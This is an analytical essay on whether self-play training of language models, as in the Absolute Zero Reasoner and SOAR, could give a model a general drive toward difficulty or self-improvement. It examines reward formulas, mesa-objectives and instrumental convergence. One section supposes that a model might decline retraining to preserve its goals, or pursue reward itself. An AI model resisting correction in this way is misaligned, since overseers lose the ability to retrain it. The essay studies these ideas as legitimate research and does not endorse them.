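# Does training one language model to set and solve its own tasks give it a drive to improve itself?

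## How one language model sets and solves its own tasks

In self-play training, language models learn from tasks that a model wrote. In one version, a single model writes a task, tries to solve it, and earns a training reward for each step. The reward for writing is high when the task is hard for the model but within its current ability. Developers hope this loop can replace the large collections of human-written problems that training usually depends on. After many thousands of rewards for tasks near the limit of its ability, the model might have a general tendency to seek difficulty and improve itself, even when nobody has asked it to. Or it might only have two skills, writing puzzles and solving them, which it uses on request.

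The idea of an artificial task-setter is older than language models, though having one language model both set and solve the tasks is more recent. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trace the idea in *Absolute Zero* (2025) to the early 2000s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explored two agents, one inventing questions for the other to answer. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues point in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) to later work in robotics, where one agent set manipulation tasks and earned a reward when a second agent failed at them.

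### Weights, policies and rewards

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until the response is complete. The same prompt can therefore yield a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

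Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and score. In the kind that matters here the score usually comes from an automatic check of the final answer: a sum must match the known total, a program must return the correct output. Nobody grades the reasoning on the way. Chen and colleagues treat each question as a problem with a single step. The model receives $x$, produces one response and gets one number $r$, and training aims to raise the average of $r$. The simplest rule for doing so, the policy gradient, changes the weights after a response like this:

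$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable. The step size $\eta$ is small, and the baseline $b$ is the average reward of comparable responses. The difference $r-b$ is the response's advantage. The update makes a response slightly more likely if its reward is above the average and slightly less likely if it is below. Working systems add safeguards. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, limit how much a single update gains from shifting the probabilities.

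The reward enters this rule only as a multiplier, and its only effect is to make some responses more likely and others less likely. The model does not receive the reward as input, and the rule works even if the model does not represent it in any way. Because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt, the effect can spread to prompts that never came up in training, but the formula alone does not determine how far.

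### One step of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

Ordinary training of this kind needs a stock of questions with known answers. Zhao and colleagues removed that need with the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system in which an existing pre-trained model (Qwen2.5-7B or its coding variant in the main experiments) writes its own puzzles in Python. The model has already learned from a great deal of human text, but people no longer supply its tasks.

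Every task comes from a triplet of a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. Each task withholds one of the three. In deduction, the model must predict the output. In abduction, it must find an input that would produce the given output. In induction, it must write the program from sample inputs and outputs and a short message. The same network, with the same weights, writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. An instruction called the role prompt determines which role it takes.

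Before training begins, the model fills a buffer of past triplets, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged. A training step for a deduction task then starts with the proposer's role prompt, into which the training program copies six triplets from the buffer as examples. The prompt instructs the model to produce something different from the examples. It also says that the new program should demand "deep algorithmic reasoning" and lists difficulty among the evaluation criteria. The prompt describes the puzzle as a kind of I.Q. test for "a test subject", but doesn't mention that the test subject is the same model or that a training run is under way.

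Suppose the model responds with a program that adds up a list of whole numbers one at a time and subtracts 7 from the running total whenever it exceeds 10. The model proposes the list 4, 9, 6, 8, 5 as input.

Python now checks the proposal. The program has to run without an error and return something. It can't use modules on a forbidden list, which covers random numbers, the clock and parts of the operating system. It must also give the same output when Python runs it again, because the puzzle needs one fixed answer. The invented program passes. Its running total goes 4, 6, 5, 6, 4, so the output is 4. That value becomes the answer key, so the model can set a deduction puzzle without knowing the solution. The triplet joins the buffer and may serve as an example in later prompts, whatever reward it later earns.

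Next the same weights receive the solver's role prompt, with the program and the input but no output, and make eight attempts. Say that two of them arrive at 4 and six lose track of the total somewhere. The solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 2/8 or 0.25. Zhao and colleagues compute the proposer's reward from the solve rate $s$ alone:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

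The invented task therefore receives a reward of 0.75. One success in eight attempts would have given 0.875, the highest reward possible with eight attempts, and seven successes would have given 0.125. A task that the solver always or never gets right receives no reward, because Zhao and colleagues reason that it offers little to learn from. They call this a learnability reward and say it captures the improvement they expect from training on the task, but the formula doesn't measure ability before and after training.

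The solver's reward is 1 if its answer matches the answer key and 0 if not. For abduction, any input that produces the right output counts as correct, because several inputs may do so. Penalties also apply to both rewards. A response with formatting errors scores −1, and a well-formatted wrong answer scores −0.5 instead of 0. A proposal that fails the Python checks counts as badly formatted. Published accounts differ on how to score tasks that the solver always or never solves. The formula above gives them 0, but *CompassPlay* (2026), which runs the same coding loop to test another proposer reward, describes a fixed penalty. In both accounts, these tasks score below any task that the solver solves only some of the time.

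Then comes the update. A reward of 0.75 may be excellent for a proposal and mediocre for a solution, so one common baseline would mix up unlike things. Zhao and colleagues keep six, one for each combination of the two roles and the three task types, and also divide by the spread of rewards within the combination:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the combination and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If the deduction proposals in the current batch have an average reward of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the invented task has an advantage of (0.75 − 0.45)/0.3 = 1, and the update makes the model more likely to write that program when given that prompt. For the solver, suppose half of the batch's deduction answers are right and the rest are wrong but well-formatted. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard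 deviation is 0.75, so a right answer has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −1.

Each advantage applies only to the tokens of its own response. The six failed attempts made the puzzle valuable to the proposer, but only the proposal gets credit for that, and the failed answers are still penalised. All the responses in the batch, 64 for each of the six combinations, are nevertheless used to update one set of weights. The general statement of the method even has a single objective, the expected proposer reward plus a weighted expected solver reward. Zhao and colleagues observed that when one role's rewards rose, the other's often fell, and called the relation mildly adversarial. The two roles are not simply opposed, because the proposer gets zero reward for unsolvable tasks.

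The loop makes the model better at coding and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained the coding variant of Qwen2.5-7B and report that its combined average over coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although every training task was a Python puzzle. *CompassPlay* repeats the training three times from the same kind of model and finds a gain of about ten points on a different set of coding tests. The proposer's tasks also became more complex and more diverse during training, according to measures of program complexity and variety that were not part of the reward. A growing preference for difficulty would produce this trend, but the reward formula should produce it equally in a model with no such preference, because the proposer stops earning reward for old puzzles once the solver masters them.

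### Who holds the weights

*PopuLoRA* (2026) notes that some systems share parameters between the task-setting and task-solving roles, while others train separate networks. These differences matter when asking whether a drive could form and what it would form in. Comparisons between systems go wrong without fixed terms for these arrangements.

With *shared weights*, the same parameters are used to set and solve tasks, and the rewards for both roles update them. The Absolute Zero Reasoner works this way. If its training produces anything like an interest in hard tasks, that interest would be in the same network that solves them.

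With *separate copies*, the proposer and the solver start as the same model but are then trained as two sets of parameters. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, train a proposer, which they call the challenger, and a solver this way, each with its own update rule. The challenger's reward still depends on the solver's results. It peaks when the solver succeeds half the time and drops when questions repeat.

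An *independent teacher* has its own weights and an objective that does not depend on how well the student does. In the common form, described by Chen and colleagues, a strong model writes a large set of examples before training starts, and the student then learns from the finished set. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several such students in optimisation modelling, the translation of practical planning problems into mathematics. They learned from problems produced with GPT-4 and human experts, and their success played no part in GPT-4's training.

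Solve-only training is a useful control when one model sets and solves tasks with the same weights. The model still writes tasks, but only the rewards for solving them update its weights. The tasks may therefore shift as the model learns to solve them, even though it is never rewarded for proposing them. If a habit appears under full training but not under solve-only training, the reward for proposing tasks may have caused it.

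The notation in a paper doesn't reliably show whether a system uses one model or two. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) write the proposer and the solver as two policies with different parameter symbols. They explain only in a footnote that both are a single model with two prompt templates, which they call common practice in systems modelled on Absolute Zero. Chen and colleagues also define two policies and mention in passing that the two share weights in their experiments. Their system differs from the Absolute Zero Reasoner in its rewards. It has no Python answer key for arithmetic and algebra, so the solver is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The proposer gets a flat reward of 1 for any question on which the attempts partly agree, whether the question is barely solvable or nearly trivial.

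Several other systems also share weights between the two roles, according to their own descriptions. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains a search agent by having one policy write questions and answer them under different system prompts. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) does the same for questions about knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and states that the two roles share parameters. Jiang and colleagues also use one set of weights but update the two roles in turn. They reward the proposer mainly for the validity and structure of its problems, and aim for problems of medium difficulty for the current solver. *CompassPlay* uses a single Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for both roles in its coding runs, but separate models for the proposer and the solver in its runs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, so results from one set of runs may not hold for the other.

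Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that the model "learns to propose tasks that maximize its own learning progress". Read plainly, this describes a loop that makes the model more likely to propose tasks with a low but non-zero solve rate, under a prompt that already asks for hard puzzles. The phrase also suggests that the model has a stake in its own improvement, which raises the question of whether it comes to want that progress.

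## What would count as a drive to seek difficulty and improve

Someone who says that a self-play model wants to make progress may mean one of four things: its training rewards progress, it is good at setting hard tasks, it prefers hard tasks during self-play, or it has a drive that also appears outside self-play. These descriptions predict different behaviour, and a model can fit the weaker ones without fitting the stronger ones.

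### A reward, a skill, a preference and a drive

The reward is used only during training, so high learnability rewards don't show what the model will do when nothing scores its puzzles.

A role-bound skill is an ability or tendency that appears only under the role prompt the model learned it with. A proposer with such a skill writes good hard puzzles when prompted to. If it can predict which puzzles a solver will barely solve, it can probably also write an easy one on request.

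Developers could test for a preference for hard tasks within self-play by removing the instruction to write hard tasks from the proposer's prompt. A model with this preference would keep writing hard puzzles even though any valid puzzle would do. It might still have no preference for difficulty when a user asks for help planning a holiday.

A drive is a tendency to pursue an outcome across many contexts, including those where the model is neither told to pursue it nor rewarded for doing so. Pursuing an outcome includes looking for another route when one closes. Suppose self-play left a model with a habit of making every answer complicated. That would be carry-over, meaning that behaviour from one training context turns up in others. It would count as a drive toward difficulty only if the model also found other ways to hard work, such as picking the harder of two assignments. The philosopher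 Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower can resist, and notes that people don't normally speak of a drive to fill out a tax return. The definition here covers only behaviour and doesn't require such an urge.

The hypothesis about shared weights makes an even stronger claim. It predicts a unified disposition, meaning one drive toward difficulty and self-improvement that governs the model as proposer, as solver and outside both roles. A model with a preference for setting hard puzzles and a separate habit of solving them carefully would not have a unified disposition.

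Three situations help tell these possibilities apart. In the first, a user lets the model choose between two equally useful tasks, one easy and one hard. In the second, a developer offers the model more training and says it may decline. In the third, a user asks for the simplest answer that works.

| What the model has | Free choice of task | Offer of further training | Request for the simplest answer |
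|---|---|---|---|
| A record of high rewards, nothing else known | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| A role-bound skill | No lean toward hard work | No lean either way | Simple answer |
| A preference within self-play | Hard puzzles as proposer, no lean elsewhere | No lean either way | Simple answer |
| A drive toward difficulty | The hard task | Accepts if the training offers hard tasks | Some pull toward a harder route |
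| A drive toward self-improvement | Whichever task teaches more | Usually accepts | Simple answer, unless a harder one would teach it something |

Other training can outweigh these leanings. Developers train most models to follow instructions, so a model with a drive toward difficulty might still give a simple answer when a user asks for one. The free choice is better evidence because no instruction competes with the drive. But a model may pick the hard task because the human writing it learned from praises people who do, so the choice is weak evidence unless the same model chose differently before self-play.

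### Difficulty, improvement and whose improvement

How hard a task is doesn't determine how much it teaches. Multiplying twelve-digit numbers without paper is hard, but a person who did it daily for a year might get better at nothing else, while a beginner can learn a good deal from simple exercises that fix a bad habit. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reruns the Absolute Zero code on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. One of its research questions is whether a lower target difficulty for the proposer would improve the model, which makes sense to ask only if harder tasks don't always lead to more improvement.

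A drive to seek difficulty also differs from a drive to improve when a user asks for the simplest answer. A needlessly elaborate answer would satisfy a drive toward difficulty. But an ordinary deployed model doesn't change its weights while it answers a user, so the extra difficulty would bring no lasting gain in ability unless developers later trained on the conversation. Making simple jobs harder is therefore poor evidence that a model has a drive to improve.

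It also matters whose improvement the model pursues. A teacher may care a great deal about her pupils' progress and little about her own. Because the proposer's prompt in the Absolute Zero Reasoner refers only to "a test subject", the model could learn what makes puzzles hard for that test subject without representing the test subject as itself. Training would then leave it with an interest in challenging some solver, and it might be just as ready to write exercises for an unrelated model.

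Software has no sharp line between self and other. Training replaces a model's current weights with slightly different ones, so a model that accepts training is, in a sense, helping a successor. Bostrom remarks that software agents which can copy themselves and swap memories may have little reason to preserve one particular implementation. A workable test is to offer the model a fixed amount of training and let it assign the training to its own weights or to another model of equal ability. A model with a drive toward self-improvement should choose its own weights, at least when no other goal is at stake.

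### Improvement as an end and as a means

Improving itself can help a system reach another goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show certain drives even if their goals look harmless. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, is a chess-playing robot. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster, it plays better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself even if its only goal is to play good chess. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, provided that the system can predict the effects of its actions and act on those predictions.

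Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means. Better reasoning is one of those means, since it tends to produce better decisions. But he notes exceptions that Omohundro's short talk leaves out. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Learning takes time and storage, and ignorance even helps with some goals. His animal example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

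A model that seeks improvement only as a means to another goal should stop when improvement no longer serves that goal. For example, a model that will only ever sort invoices, and already sorts them perfectly, has no use for more training. It should still seek to improve if it has an intrinsic drive, meaning that it seeks improvement for its own sake.

A model's refusal of training is harder to interpret, because training can change a system's goals as well as its abilities. Omohundro expects a system to be very careful about any change that might subtly alter its goals. Bostrom explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. A model could therefore value greater ability but still decline training that threatened its other goals. A model with an intrinsic drive to improve might also decline training that it expected to remove that drive.

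Both arguments assume a goal that reaches some way into the future. The self-play described above gives a model little practice in pursuing such goals. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a proposed task earns no extra reward if the model performs better a thousand steps later. If a self-play model did treat improvement as a means to a longer-range goal, that goal probably came from somewhere else, such as its other training.

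### What a trained network may come to aim at

A network trained on a reward may end up pursuing something other than what the reward measures. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised *to do* from what it optimises *for*. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimise for anything. Most trained networks could be like the cap, but some might search through possible outputs or plans for those that best meet an objective inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call the training criterion the base objective and the one inside the network the mesa-objective. They also define a behavioural objective, the one that a system's behaviour appears to serve. A drive, as defined above, is closest to a behavioural objective that stays the same across contexts.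 It doesn't require an internal search, and Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary for coherent goals.

They illustrate the gap with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same rewards. Put both in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, and they go different ways. The proposer's training leaves a similar gap. The formula pays for puzzles that the solver usually but not always fails. A network could earn that reward by aiming at any of the following:

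- long programs with many steps, because such programs usually scored well;
- difficulty short of impossibility;
- a solver that fails often;
- the solver's improvement, or its own;
- the reward itself.

During training, these aims could lead to nearly the same puzzles. Hubinger and colleagues use a cleaning robot to illustrate two ways this can happen. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors cleans them as a side effect, just as a proposer that liked difficulty would earn its reward as a side effect of setting hard puzzles. Another robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner and cleans floors because that is the easiest way to get it. Similarly, a proposer that wanted to improve might set itself hard puzzles because they helped it do so.

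Why would a network develop an aim at all, when a large stock of habits might do? Part of the answer that Hubinger and colleagues propose is variety. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Let $P$ be the work that training can do in total and $N$ the number of task types, each of which needs a policy of its own. Let $x$ be the work that the trained network does by itself when it meets a task, and $f(x)$ the training work it takes to build a network capable of that. Training spreads what remains over all the task types, so the best $x$ is

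$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

With made-up values of $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$, the best $x$ is 0.5 for 10 types of task and 5 for 100 types. The more varied the tasks, the greater the benefit of building a network that works things out for itself. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications.

The rest of their answer is that training tends to favour compact solutions, and a general method for finding a path through a maze is more compact than a list of every turn in a long one. By the same logic, the rule "write something at the edge of what the solver can do" may be more compact than a list of program types that happen to be hard. Both arguments make it more plausible that self-play produces a network that searches for good puzzles, but neither shows what the search would aim at or whether it would run without the proposer's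 prompt.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that even if training selects for reward, the trained agent may not want reward. Turner notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. In his account, reward strengthens the processing that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can, the updates strengthen trash-collecting routines, because the robot's network is processing trash and cans at the time. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no trained tendency to press it.

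In proposer training, the network reads a request for a hard puzzle and writes a program that meets it. The prompt doesn't mention learning or the reward formula. The same reasoning therefore suggests that training would most likely make the network better at responding to requests for difficulty. Training is less likely to create a preference for difficulty without a request, and less likely still to create a wish to improve. This ranking is an inference from Turner's mechanism, which he described three years before the Absolute Zero Reasoner existed.

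His argument covers only policy-gradient methods, which include the kind of training at issue here, but it has gaps that matter for language models. He grants that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because all the tasks have reward in common, whereas each task's own routines are reinforced only on that task. He also says he has not analysed training that starts from a pre-trained language model, which has already processed many human texts about rewards, practice and ambition. If common elements are strengthened most, though, difficulty is a better candidate than reward for the proposer, since every proposer prompt includes a request for it.

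*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with him and thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Even if Gwern is right, this would not show that the model wants to improve, because a proposer that aimed only at its own reward would earn more with a weaker solver, as long as the solver still succeeded occasionally.

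Robotics researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates, pursues and masters its own goals (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*). Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of what to achieve and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress toward it. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, expect such agents to move from easier to harder goals until they have mastered every skill within reach.

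The Absolute Zero Reasoner partly fits the description. It writes its own tasks, but Python checks the answers and a fixed formula scores the proposals, whereas Colas and colleagues want autotelic agents to generate their learning signals too. Even a perfect fit would not establish a drive, because in this literature the motivation can be part of the algorithm that engineers build around the network. The whole training system then seeks new goals by design, but the network may stop doing so once that algorithm is off, and a drive would have to remain in its weights even then.

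### A chess program, an examiner and a student

Zhao and colleagues liken their method to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so its games stayed close to the limit of its ability and it improved enormously. It still had no drive to seek difficulty or improve. It never chose an opponent, and its developers wrote the search code that picked its moves, guided by what the network had learned. Against a beginner, it would just look for winning moves. Omohundro's chess robot does have a reason to improve itself, but that reason comes from the goals and actions he gives it, which reach beyond the current game, and not from learning by self-play.

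Suppose an examiner is paid to write difficult exams but will write an easy one for the same fee. She has a skill she uses for her job, and years of practice don't turn it into a drive. Now suppose her employer also has her take her own exams and pays her more when she nearly fails them. This is roughly the proposer's position. She may become very good at finding her own weak spots and still not seek out anything difficult in her free time. If she started writing difficult quizzes for her friends, her interest in difficulty would have carried over beyond her job, but only as an interest in making things hard for other people. Taking up subjects she was bad at, without being paid to, would be evidence of a drive to improve herself.

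The student who picks hard problems only when a teacher grades them is a less clear case. He may have a habit tied to the classroom, or he may want good grades everywhere and pick hard problems to get them. If the teacher starts giving the same grade for easy problems, a student who wants grades will switch to those, but one acting from habit will keep picking hard ones, at least for a while. Neither has a drive toward difficulty. A student who kept choosing hard problems through the summer would be better evidence of one. If he dropped hard problems that taught him nothing and took up dull exercises on his weak points, that would suggest he wanted to improve.

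### The argument in four premises

The case that shared weights produce a unified disposition, and that a separate teacher would not, rests on four premises:

1. The proposer's reward pays for the model's own improvement.
2. Shared weights put that lesson in the network that also acts.
3. The network stores the lesson as a general aim and not as a role-bound skill.
4. A separate teacher would keep the aim out of the learner.

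In the strongest version of the argument, a language model begins self-play with concepts of difficulty, practice and learning that it acquired from human text. To earn reward as a proposer, it must repeatedly find tasks near the edge of its own ability, across many different programs. Because the successful proposals share this feature and training favours compact rules, training builds on the model's existing concepts and strengthens a single tendency to look for tasks it can learn from. The same network then learns from those tasks as the solver. When developers later use it as an agent that plans its own work, the tendency persists, and the agent looks for difficult tasks that would improve its abilities. A student that only received tasks from another model would not have been trained to look for such tasks.

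The reward encourages improvement only if the puzzles with the highest rewards also teach the model more than the others. Using the same weights to set and solve puzzles makes any improvement the model's own, but it can't make a hard puzzle instructive. If the highest-reward puzzles don't teach the model more, the rest of the argument may still support a different conclusion, that the model seeks difficulty but is indifferent to getting better.

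The claim about shared weights is trivially true in a weak sense, because the proposer's rewards change the same parameters the model later uses to answer users. But the argument also requires those changes to affect what the model does when it uses tools or chooses between assignments. They might not, because a large network can store different behaviour for different prompts.

The step from a skill to a general aim needs the most evidence. Every rewarded proposal came with the proposer's prompt, so "seek difficulty when this prompt appears" fits the rewards as well as "seek difficulty" does. The solver's rewards don't support the general aim either, because the solver receives its task and earns reward for a right answer, so a taste for hard tasks would gain it nothing. An aim of self-improvement would explain both roles better, since a model that wanted to improve would have a reason both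 to set suitable tasks and to work hard at them. But the reward matches that aim less directly, because the proposer's formula measures failed attempts, which are closer to difficulty than to improvement.

The premise about a separate teacher matters only for the comparison. If it were false, a shared-weight model could still have a drive, but shared weights would not be its cause. The premise holds only if the student does not pick up the aim from the tasks it receives or from the human text it learned from earlier. The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom suggest that a student with sufficiently long-term goals could also work out that greater ability would serve those goals, and seek to improve without ever having set a task.

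## Whether the task-setting reward pays for improvement

The first premise is that the proposer is rewarded for the model's own improvement. Zhao and colleagues intend their reward to do this, but they calculate it only from how often the solver fails, so the premise depends on how closely failure tracks learning. Some newer systems reward the proposer for something closer to learning itself, so the two kinds of reward can be compared.

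### Difficulty and progress

The distinction is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed making an artificial agent curious by rewarding improvement in its predictions. An agent rewarded for failed predictions, which mark things it hasn't learned, could watch television static forever, because nobody can predict static. An agent rewarded for improvement gets nothing for watching static or for studying a subject it has already mastered. In the 2000s, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan built the idea into robots, using an algorithm that tracked a robot's prediction errors in different kinds of activity and steered it toward the activities where the errors were falling fastest. Researchers call the rewarded quantity learning progress, the gain in ability that comes from practising something.

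The static problem also arises in self-play. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train two networks from random starting weights. One writes short programs, and the other learns to predict the bytes those programs print. They rejected the idea of rewarding the program-writer for output that was hard to predict, because mixing in random bytes can make output arbitrarily hard to predict without giving the other network anything to learn.

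Absolute Zero requires a puzzle to give the same answer each time Python runs it, and it gives no reward for setting tasks that the solver never solves. These checks rule out the crudest ways to earn reward without improvement, but Absolute Zero still rewards difficulty within those limits.

### The expected reward for a puzzle

Suppose the solver has a true probability $p$ of solving a puzzle and makes $n$ attempts. The measured solve rate will vary from one batch of attempts to the next. If the proposer always received one minus the solve rate, its average reward would be $1-p$. The rule that a puzzle with no failures earns zero changes nothing, because one minus the solve rate is already zero there. The rule that a puzzle with no successes earns zero does matter. It takes away a reward of 1 that would otherwise arrive with probability $(1-p)^n$. Leaving format penalties aside, the expected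 reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = (1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The proposer's expected reward is greatest at $p = 1 - n^{-1/(n-1)}$. With eight attempts ($n = 8$), it peaks at about 0.65, near $p = 0.26$.

The solver's own reward is 1 or 0, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. Variance matters because a policy-gradient update depends on how far each reward lies from the average. If the attempts at a puzzle all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average, and the update doesn't favor one response over another. *Frontier Learning* makes this point about GRPO, a widely used training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Variance is highest when the solver gets a puzzle right half the time, so by this measure those puzzles are the best.

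| Chance that the solver succeeds | Proposer's expected reward (8 attempts) | Variance of the solver's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With eight attempts per puzzle, the proposer earns nearly five times as much for a puzzle that the solver gets right one time in ten as for one that it gets wrong one time in ten, although the solver's results have the same variance on both. The reward therefore favours tasks that the solver usually fails. More attempts strengthen this effect. With 64, the proposer earns the most for tasks that the solver gets right about 6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, which is roughly true with eight attempts but false with many. With eight attempts, a penalty of 0.5 for puzzles that the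 solver always or never solves would raise the success rate that earns the most only to about 30%.

Variance is a rough guide to learning, because it indicates how strongly a puzzle can change the solver's weights but not whether the change helps with any other puzzle. The Absolute Zero Reasoner also compares each answer with the average for a whole task type, so even a puzzle with no correct answers has some effect on the solver. Still, if the aim were to select tasks by their training signal, a reward that peaked at a success rate of one half would fit better. Yu and colleagues train a challenger with such a reward.

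The training program scores each puzzle before the weights change and never measures afterwards whether the solver got better, which further weakens the link between reward and improvement. Suppose that training on one puzzle raises the solver's chance of success from 0.26 to 0.6. The proposer gets no bonus for that improvement, and if it writes the same puzzle again, its expected reward drops from 0.65 to 0.40. If the solver's weights were frozen, the proposer could repeat the puzzle and keep earning an expected 0.65.

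In real training the solver does learn, so the proposer has to set harder tasks to keep getting reward. But the proposer is then responding to improvement that the solver's reward produced.

The formula also doesn't require any concept of self. Its only input is the solve rate, which could just as well be another model's. *CompassPlay* uses the same difficulty reward whether the proposer and solver share weights or are separate models. When they share weights, the proposer writes puzzles for itself, but only because engineers connected the roles that way.

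### Training a copy and measuring the gain

A reward for learning progress in the strict sense has to wait until some learning has happened. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system, SOAR, that does wait. It starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and a stock of competition mathematics problems on which that model failed 128 times out of 128. One copy is the teacher. It never sees the hard problems. It writes questions with answers, in sets of 64, and the other copy, the student, trains on a set for ten steps. The student then attempts a sample of the hard problems. If $X$ is the set of questions, $\theta$ the student's weights before training and $\theta'(X)$ its weights afterwards, the teacher's reward is

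$$R(X) = \text{Acc}(\theta'(X)) - \text{Acc}(\theta)$$

where Acc is accuracy on the sampled hard problems. Sundaram and colleagues train several students on each set and average the gains, because a single short training run is noisy. Afterwards the student goes back to its earlier weights. Once the teacher's recent rewards average more than one percentage point, an improved student becomes the new starting point, and later questions have to help a stronger student.

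The resulting questions did help students learn. Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh students on the hard problems together with the question sets that had produced lasting gains, then counted how many unseen hard problems each student solved at least once in 32 attempts. Students trained only on hard problems solved 9.6 percent of the unseen ones from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Adding the teacher's questions raised that score by 9.3 percentage points, and raised the score on HARP, a second collection, by 4.2 points. Using four times as much computation on the hard problems alone raised the MATH score by only 2.8 points.

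An AI judge found that only about a third of the useful questions came with a fully correct answer and that 63 percent were well posed. Sundaram and colleagues trained other teachers with a learnability reward that favoured questions of moderate difficulty, modelled on systems such as Absolute Zero. Those teachers gave correct answers more often, 55 percent of the time, but their students learned less on average.

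The three learnability teachers that Sundaram and colleagues trained were also inconsistent. Some produced very effective questions, but one teacher's students made little or no progress on any of the three problem collections. The learnability teachers' questions had also become less varied. The untrained model scored about 35 on an estimate of how many distinct ideas a sample of 128 questions contains, while the SOAR teachers scored 32 and 35 and the learnability teachers scored 11. Three teachers built on one 3-billion-parameter model can't show how often such training goes wrong, but they do show that a proposer trained on a learnability reward can end up writing questions that teach almost nothing.

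SOAR comes closest to the first premise in rewarding observed improvement, but it rewards the teacher for improvement in the student, a separate copy of the model. When Sundaram and colleagues gave the hard problems to the trained teacher, it solved them no better than the original model. Improvement here also means only a higher score on an exam that the researchers picked.

Rewarding measured improvement takes a lot of compute and gives only coarse feedback on individual tasks. *CompassPlay* reports trying SOAR's reward in the Absolute Zero coding loop, where one model both sets and solves the tasks. Each step needed 16 short training runs, and all 64 tasks in a group received the same reward, whether or not they had contributed to the gain. After 20 steps, the model scored lower on coding and mathematics than it had at the start. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe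 in five ways, so it is poor evidence against SOAR. However, it suggests that rewarding measured progress will not automatically work better than a substitute that needs less compute.

### Predicting the gain from gradients

*CompassPlay*'s own method predicts the gain without any extra training. Its starting point is that two tasks with the same solve rate can exercise quite different skills. A small set of reference problems with known solutions represents the skills the developers want. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ be the solver's average loss on the reference solutions, a number that is low when the model gives those solutions a high probability, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be its gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the proposed task. If the solver took a small step of size $\eta$ to get better at the proposed task, the loss on the reference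 problems would fall by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

The inner product on the right is positive when learning the new task would also help with the reference problems. It also grows with the length of $g$, so a task could score highly just by producing a large gradient. *CompassPlay* therefore divides by both lengths and rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, a number from −1 to 1. Only tasks that the solver solves some of the time qualify. The training program computes the cosine at the solver's current weights and discards the gradients, so the solver never takes the imagined step and the method does not check whether the predicted improvement would occur.

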